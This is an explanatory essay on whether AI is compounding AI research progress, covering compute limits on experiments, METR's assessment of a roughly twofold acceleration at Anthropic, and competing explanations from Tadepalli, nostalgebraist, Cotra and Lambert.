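In Go, self-play has an exact simulator that takes almost no compute to run, and each game ends with a clear winner. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. AI can write the code for ten experiments in the time it used to take to write the code for one, but running ten experiments still takes ten times as much compute as running one.

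Small experiments use less compute, but they don't reliably predict the results of large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) in which algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by 1.5 a year at small scale and by 2.5 at the scale of leading models. Some improvements therefore help only in large training runs. In an extreme case, capability might equal min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 unless T also rises.

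This limit may not be permanent. Companies may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, a shortage of compute would push them to look for other kinds of algorithms. Researchers also don't know how well extra labour can replace experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

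An experiment may also measure the wrong thing. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that agents can already lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, but that a lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to people. He thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once, which is a very different skill from optimising a single number.

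In other respects, research has more room for compounding than Go does. Algorithmic efficiency has no known limit comparable to perfect play, and a better training method can improve the system that searches for even better methods. AlphaGo Zero's training could not change its own learning rule, whereas research at an AI company includes changing how its models learn.

Better models can also earn more money, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate, slower loop. It could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop stayed below 1, but it would depend on customers, investors and chip factories. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

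### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI's contribution to AI research is compounding inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

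METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which covers unreleased models as well as released ones. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
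| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggested two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration is smaller than the main estimate.

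METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

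These estimates cover well-specified tasks with clear answers that benchmarks can score, and METR is uncertain how performance on them relates to wider real-world ability. An acceleration limited to such tasks would be narrow in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid releasing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would show whether the loop is getting stronger. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

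The visible part of the record suggests that Anthropic's public account was cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators.

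Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What caused the speed-up

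The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 may come from a one-time boost from reasoning training, rather than from AI helping with research. On the public Epoch index, the best models' scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores sped up only a year later, when their rate of improvement also doubled suddenly, and that rate was roughly steady both before and after the change.

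This explanation fits METR's view that other factors helped to start the acceleration. It also shows that a faster pace can last without AI doing the research, because coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's change. METR attributes the continuing acceleration at Anthropic mainly to AI, but its reasons are redacted, so nostalgebraist's explanation is hard to rule out.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts more weight on Anthropic's unreleased models. The released models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Including the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and he thinks this rules out a single jump. But the internal models would also fit a lasting change in the rate of progress in late 2025, so they do not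 establish what caused the acceleration.

Another possible explanation is growth in research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to run more experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. The paper uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI makes labour four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast with the same research compute, and four times as fast if the company also quadruples that compute.

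METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On this account, 55 per cent of that share is due to AI and 45 per cent to research compute. AI is then responsible for 44 per cent of the total acceleration, research compute for 36 per cent, and other causes for the remaining 20 per cent.

The argument depends on Anthropic being able to get more research compute without paying sharply more for each extra unit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, because extra compute has to come from buying more chips or taking them away from training and customers. But he calculates that AI's share would reach 80 per cent only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. Anthropic has also not published how much research compute it used, so the claim that it grew is an inference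 from what a sensible company would do. One employee METR interviewed did say that researchers were now limited by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code.

The split of credit between AI and compute depends partly on definitions, since Anthropic might not have wanted the extra experiments without AI to design and code them. But Tadepalli's distinction matters for self-sustaining acceleration, which means what the loop can do with compute held fixed. If acceleration depends on ever more experimental compute, it can go only as fast as the company can obtain that compute.

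### Doubling once and continuing to accelerate

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's figures and works out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If the two previously contributed equally, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of two to three.
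2. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and experimental compute keeps growing at its old rate, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She puts it at roughly tenfold today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to her figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and a randomised study in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Tadepalli's argument also weakens the second step. If Anthropic tripled its research compute as well, a threefold speed-up in labour would be enough to triple algorithmic progress.

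Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the speed-up keeps growing as models improve, leads to superintelligence within a year. It assumes that the acceleration compounds, so it is not evidence that it does. Still, the pace has surprised forecasters. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. A year later, METR's best guess was that Anthropic's capability gains had already doubled in speed.

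We would also expect a doubling from a loop too weak to sustain itself. Suppose the loop's strength rises from zero to 0.6 and stays there, while staff and experimental compute keep growing at their old rates. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, algorithmic progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times its old rate, which is within the range Cotra infers from METR's estimate. Growth in training compute would raise the rate further. Progress would stay faster as long as those inputs kept growing, but it would not keep accelerating.

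Lambert expects something like this, which he calls lossy self-improvement. He expects models to become central to AI development, but friction to keep the long-run trend closer to a straight line than to an exponential. He doubts that companies can usefully direct thousands of agents at one problem, because similar models propose similar solutions and people still have to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The limit follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents can split 90 per cent of a project among themselves, ten of them finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 finish it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can finish it ten times as fast.

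This argument is weakest where it relies on human supervision, because better models may need less of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

If loop strength stays constant below 1 and staff and compute grow steadily, Anthropic's AECI scores should eventually follow a steeper but roughly straight line. If loop strength is above 1, the line should keep bending upwards even if the company stops adding staff and chips. One year of scores, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too little data to distinguish the two cases. A later upward bend would not be enough to distinguish them either if Anthropic was also speeding up its chip purchases. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask companies to publish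 how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models.
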